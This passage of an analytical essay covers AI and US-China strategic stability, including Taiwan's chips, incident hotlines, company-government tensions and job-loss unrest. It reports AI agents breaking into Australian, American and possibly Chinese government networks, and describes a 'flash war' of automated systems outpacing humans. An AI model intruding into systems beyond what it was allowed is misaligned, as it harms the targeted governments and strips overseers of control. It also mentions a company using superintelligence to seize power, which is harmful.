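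Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She thinks governments would not need to inspect one another's models if they could track test results and compute use. She also thinks AGI could eventually help in a crisis by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Miles Brundage sees haste as the greater danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only a few days to a few weeks to examine one. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation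 within weeks.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. If Brundage's forecast is right, the uncertain period will be short even if no one speeds up. Kreps's case also depends on openness, and she accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone. A race gives both sides more reason to keep secrets, so it seems an unreliable way to get the clarity she wants.

Better information does not always prevent war either. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give him that much. Powell uses this case to show that better information can reveal that an opponent wants more than a state will concede without fighting. Openness about AI would calm a government that had overestimated its rival. But if the rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, openness could remove the doubt that had kept the government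 from attacking. Openness is therefore most useful early, while neither country is close to such an advantage.

### Taiwan

Taiwan had about 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the rest, according to an estimate by the American chip industry. TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but it still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan.

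Some people call Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield". The United States and China both use Taiwanese chips, and a war would probably stop production even if the factories survived, since they need foreign parts, materials and servicing. China would therefore be unlikely to capture a working industry, and the United States has an extra reason to defend the island.

Taiwan's chip industry protects the island less if only one side depends on it. American export controls already deny China the best AI chips made in Taiwan, so China would lose less than the United States if production there stopped. World AI compute has been growing so fast that a one-year halt in new chips would leave American companies with about 30% of the compute they had expected. If American compute then stopped growing while China doubled its own every year with domestic chips, China would need about four years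 to close a 16-fold gap.

A blockade of Taiwan could thus slow American AI without an attack on the American homeland. It would be a form of mutual sabotage, though an enormously damaging one. China would lose trade and the Taiwanese chips it uses in ordinary electronics, and could end up at war with the United States. Mueller notes that in such a war, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent, even if the war had started for other reasons.

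The military odds and Taiwanese politics would probably matter more than chips in China's decision whether to attack Taiwan, which it claimed long before it took an interest in AI. But chips could make an attack more attractive if Chinese leaders also feared losing the AI race for good. Other countries' dependence on Taiwanese chips deters China most when China also depends on them.

Taiwan is also difficult to bargain over because whoever controls it gains strength for the next dispute. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. He finds that this problem leads to war only if the territory can't change hands in pieces small enough to avoid a sudden shift in power. Taiwan's chip factories are close together and depend on one another, so neither side could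 hand over the industry in small pieces.

Chip sales are much easier to divide. Washington could let China buy a set amount of Taiwanese chips as long as the strait stayed peaceful, which would give Beijing something to lose but also give China more compute. More chip factories outside Taiwan would make a blockade less useful against the United States, but might also make Americans less willing to defend the island.

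### When an AI agent breaks into a foreign government

When OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack because it is an American ally. The agents had also broken into American sites, which suggested an accident, since the United States was unlikely to attack itself. A Chinese ministry that found the same agents in its network might have more reason to suspect an attack, because China is not an American ally and the ministry might have no evidence that American sites were also breached.

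Beijing might also doubt that a private company had acted alone. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat leading players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. The Pentagon has since given AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the suspicion has some basis.

No single piece of evidence would settle the matter. Investigators could ask whether the agents chose targets of military value, whether they broke into unrelated sites too, and whether the company stopped them when told. A prompt warning from Washington would help, but a government could also send one to disguise an attack.

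A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the circumstances matter. Suppose Beijing thinks 10% of such break-ins are deliberate in calm times and 50% in a crisis. It expects Washington to warn it promptly after 90% of accidental break-ins and 30% of deliberate ones.

| Chance that the break-in was deliberate | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| After a prompt warning | 4% | 25% |
| Without a warning | 44% | 88% |

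The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could therefore prevent a serious mistake in calm times, but it would help less during a crisis, when Beijing would still have considerable doubt even after a prompt warning.

Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. Brundage worries that AI could leave them too little time to decide. He describes a "flash war" in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, by analogy with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Hotlines might be too slow unless governments had prepared for this.

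The two views are compatible. A break-in like OpenAI's would probably not lead to war as long as people chose the response. Governments can preserve that protection by requiring human approval before they retaliate. Better ways of identifying attackers would help too.

### Companies that rival governments

A government can keep its promises about AI only if the companies that build it cooperate. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading laboratories also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch a government unprepared.

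Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 showed that neither side was fully in control. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal sees as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate other technology firms. Yet US forces were still relying on its Claude model at the time.

The dispute could also make American promises of restraint less credible. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. A company's limits on its models could reassure a rival only if the rival believed the US government would leave them in place, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives Beijing a reason to doubt that it would.

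Still, companies are much weaker than governments in some respects. The June 2026 access cut-off showed that Washington could make Anthropic withdraw a model worldwide within hours. Segal writes that a company with superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, but no company is close to having an army or a police force today. He writes that there is little question the Communist Party is in command in China.

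A more immediate danger is that a company breaks a promise its government has made, for instance by selling a dangerous system abroad or hiding an accident. Clear laws on military use and a legal duty to report accidents would make American promises more dependable. These rules would have to bind the government as well as companies. Otherwise, foreign governments would expect the next administration to rewrite them.

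### Unrest from job losses

The commitment problem can also arise inside a country. Powell argues that some coups and civil wars happen because political groups can't trust one another to share the country's wealth after power shifts.

AI could shift power from workers to the owners of AI systems. Suppose a government promises lifelong payments to people who lose their jobs. Workers can defend that promise today by striking, but a strike would have little effect once machines did their work. If workers expect a later government to cut the payments, they have a reason to resist automation while they still have influence.

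Unrest caused by job losses could either stabilize or upset the international balance. A government preoccupied at home might avoid foreign conflict, or it might seek a confrontation to unite the country. It could also start to look like a declining state that a rival could soon coerce. The outcome would depend on the government, so job losses are a poor predictor of war.

Job losses from AI are also not yet large enough to test the argument, since even the number of American software developers was still rising in early 2026. The programmes CNAS recommends to cushion these losses might work better if they gave citizens shares in AI companies instead of promising future benefits, since governments would find it harder to take property away than to cut a payment.

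### How directly each threat would break the balance

The table ranks the threats by how directly each could break a condition of the equilibrium, starting with those that need the fewest other events to happen first. The ranking is a judgment and does not reflect how likely each threat is.

| Threat | Condition at risk | What else would have to happen | What would soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast shift in power | No state expects to become defenceless soon | Attacking has to look cheap enough | Limited technology sharing; nuclear forces that can survive an attack |
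| 2. Misjudged AI | No state expects to become defenceless soon | Leaders have to believe a mistaken estimate, and attacking has to look cheap enough | Early openness about tests and compute |
| 3. Taiwan | Each state gains more from the arrangement than from breaking it | Beijing has to think that force would work and be worth the cost | Chip sales tied to peace; factories elsewhere |
| 4. AI accident | The arrangement can absorb accidents and crises | A government has to mistake it for an attack and retaliate | Prompt warnings; human approval before retaliation |
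| 5. Uncontrolled companies | The arrangement can absorb accidents and crises | A company has to break its government's promise, and a rival has to blame the government | Clear law on military use; a duty to report accidents |
| 6. Unrest | No state expects to become defenceless soon | Job losses have to be large, weaken the state and alarm its leaders | Income or property for people who lose work |

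Misjudgement is almost as serious a threat to the equilibrium as a real shift in power, because the equilibrium depends on what states expect. A state that wrongly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage can make the same decision it would make if the belief were true.

The order of these threats also depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is gradual and rivals can copy it, the first threat becomes much weaker, and Taiwan would probably be the most serious because that dispute could turn into a war without a breakthrough in AI. If recursive self-improvement begins, the first two threats would become more urgent, and governments would have less time to negotiate over technology or build chip factories outside Taiwan.
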